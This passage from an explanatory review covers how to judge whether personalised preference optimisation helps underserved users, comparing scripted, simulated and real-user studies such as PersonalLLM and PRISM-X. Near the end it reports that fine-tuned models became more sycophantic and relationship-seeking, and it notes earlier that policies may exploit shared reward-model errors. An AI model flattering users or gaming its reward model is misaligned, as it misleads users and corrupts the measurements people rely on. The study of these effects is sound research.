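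New episodes alone do not solve this problem, because they correct for luck in measuring a policy, and a policy whose training went badly will do badly in every episode. Kim and Choi use new episodes for evaluation, but they chose the hard targets for their closer study because RM and RM+RND had done worst on them. Luck is an unlikely explanation for the hardest of these, where RM made no progress over three runs even as its training budget rose eightfold. It is harder to rule out for the rescued users in their case studies, whom they picked to illustrate the effect.

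Kim and Choi do not report how many users were worse off under CurriPO than under RM. Since they know every scripted user's preferences and satisfaction, they could count these users from their existing results.

The reliability of the changes depends more on the number of complete training runs than on the number of users. CurriPO may give the same policy to 20 users, so one bad policy can lower 20 scores at once. Treating these scores as independent would make the error bars too narrow. A safer method is to average the change across the listed users in each run, then measure how much that average varies between runs.

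Finally, the test should measure true utility, because a policy can score highly under the reward model used in training without satisfying the user. Kim and Choi can calculate true utility from the scripts, but a developer with human users has to show them the new behaviour and ask how satisfied they are. Recording the reward model's score alongside their answers would help distinguish a faulty reward model from failed training.

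### Whose judgments define success

Wu and Bodhwani separate what a model should do about disagreement from whose judgments define success. They treat personalisation for individuals as related to, but separate from, representing a population. A system that accurately predicts one person's preferences may not cover the range of views in a population, and matching the population's views can still leave a particular person with an unsuitable reply.

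The evidence a developer needs therefore depends on the claim. Claiming that Chloe is better off requires Chloe's judgment, while claiming that a method helps the underserved users of a chatbot in some country requires judgments from a sample of those users. Kim and Choi's experiments support a claim about scripted users whose preferences come from ranges the researchers chose. They don't estimate how many real people would be hard-to-optimise users.

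Even one person's judgment can depend on when and how someone asks for it. An exoskeleton wearer may like a gait on the first day but find it tiring after a month. A physiotherapist may also object to a gait the wearer enjoys. A developer has to decide in advance whether to define success by the wearer's first impression, later opinion or medical outcome.

Wu and Bodhwani propose a minimum standard for reports. Researchers should name the people whose judgments they use and explain how they selected those people. They should also describe how they collected the judgments and the candidate replies, how they obtained the model's outputs, and which measure tests their claim. When they draw conclusions about groups, they should report group sizes and a measure of uncertainty.

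### Scripted, simulated and real users

Scripted users are useful for testing whether a training method works as intended. A script can score any new behaviour instantly, its true utility is known exactly, and researchers can repeat an experiment as often as they like. They can also create hard cases, such as a user who wants a speed that nobody else wants. But the researchers decide what the scripted users value and how common each preference is, so the results cannot show whether real preferences have the same pattern.

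Zollo, Siah and colleagues (2025), in *PersonalLLM*, simulate chatbot users with more complicated tastes. This is the benchmark behind one of Zhao and colleagues' test populations, and each user's utility is a weighted sum of the scores of ten public reward models, $R_1$ to $R_{10}$:

$$g_u(x,y)=\sum_{b=1}^{10}w_{u,b}\,R_b(x,y).$$

Zollo and colleagues draw each user's weights from a Dirichlet distribution, which produces random sets of weights that add up to 1. Its parameter $\alpha$ controls how evenly the weight is spread. Their benchmark has 10,402 prompts, each with eight replies from strong language models. The simulated users often disagree about which reply is best, and one reply wins a majority of them on only about half of the prompts. When Zollo and colleagues instead used a reward model to judge replies on behalf of people described in a prompt, one reply won a majority on close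 to 90% of the prompts.

These users can score new replies, so researchers can use them to evaluate a newly trained language model. But their scores have no natural zero, so researchers would have to choose one before calculating Nash satisfaction. Policies might also learn to exploit mistakes that several of the ten reward models share.

The choice of $\alpha$ matters especially for curriculum methods. At $\alpha=0.05$, the value in Zollo and colleagues' main experiments, about 91% of users put more than half of their weight on a single reward model. Most users therefore fall into ten clusters, with few between them. A higher $\alpha$ gives more users mixed tastes but also makes users more alike. Researchers who adapt CurriPO to language models could run it at several values of $\alpha$ to see how much it depends on users with intermediate preferences.

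Zollo and colleagues do not claim that their simulated users closely resemble people, but they did compare the simulated population's answers to American opinion surveys with those of real respondents, using a score that is 1 for a perfect match. The simulated users scored 0.839 for the population as a whole, higher than any of the language models in an earlier study. They also scored higher than those models for 59 of 60 demographic groups. But Zollo and colleagues compared the same simulated population with every group, and it scored almost the same for Black respondents (0.833) as for white ones (0.832), so these scores do not show that the simulation contains users who resemble the members of any particular group. The surveys also measure opinions rather than which chatbot replies people like.

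Other simulations start from real behaviour. *From 1,000,000 Users to Every User* (Li, Guan and colleagues, 2026) builds users from forum posts, though it describes these simulated users as inferred proxies.

Studying real people can reveal preferences that designers didn't anticipate. Kirk, Whitefield and colleagues recruited 1,500 people born in 75 countries for *The PRISM Alignment Dataset* (2024). Of these, 1,396 held 8,011 conversations with 21 language models and rated the replies on a slider from "Terrible" to "Perfect". The researchers recorded each rating as a score from 1 to 100 but didn't show participants the number. All the participants spoke English, and the sample leans towards white, Western and educated people.

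The slider captures how strongly a person prefers one reply to another, but Kirk and colleagues warn that its scores are harder to compare between people than rankings are. One person may be as satisfied at 60 as another is at 85. A person with a low average rating may therefore be underserved or may just rate strictly. Subtracting each person's average removes differences in strictness along with any information about who is less satisfied overall.

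Researchers can use stored ratings to test whether a reward model predicts those ratings, but not whether a participant would like a new policy, because the ratings cover only the replies that participants saw. The replies offered also limit which preferences people can express. *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture*, which introduced the Community Alignment dataset, reports a study of 15,000 people in five countries whose preferences varied much more than the replies of 21 leading language models. Prompting models for deliberately different replies helped alignment methods learn people's differing preferences.

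In *PRISM-X* (Kirk, Liu and colleagues, 2026), 530 participants from the original PRISM study returned two years later to test four models: an ordinary Llama model, one with a description of the user in its prompt, one fine-tuned on everyone's PRISM ratings, and one fine-tuned with a learned vector for each user. Participants did not know which model was which. In each of four trials, they sent one opening message to all four models and compared the replies, then continued all four conversations before ranking and rating them.

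People preferred both fine-tuned models to the other two, but the personalised one was only slightly better than the one trained on pooled ratings. A small average gain could mean that personalisation does little for anyone or a lot for a few people. If it raised the ratings of a tenth of participants by 20 points and didn't change the rest, the average would rise by only two points.

Finding those few people would require more trials. Suppose a participant's ratings of the same model vary between conversations with a standard deviation of 20 points. After four trials, the estimated difference between two models for that person would have a standard error of about 14 points. Researchers could use two of the trials to identify people whom the pooled model serves badly and the other two to measure whether the personalised model serves them better. This would avoid regression to the mean, but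 the results would be reliable only for groups, not individuals.

Kirk and colleagues also repeated the experiment with GPT-4o playing each participant. The simulated participants ranked the four models in roughly the same order as the real ones. But they predicted each person's individual judgments far less accurately than that person's own consistency would allow, and they favoured replies in certain screen positions more strongly than people did. Such simulations may be good enough for comparing average satisfaction, but they are much less suitable for finding underserved users, because a simulation can get the average right while misidentifying the least satisfied people.

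High ratings from real people don't prove that users have benefited either. Fine-tuning made the models more sycophantic and more inclined to seek a relationship with the user. Participants rated both traits highly, but Kirk and colleagues warn that the long-term effects may be harmful. To find out whether underserved users have benefited, a developer would need to ask them again after weeks of use, including those who have stopped using the chatbot.
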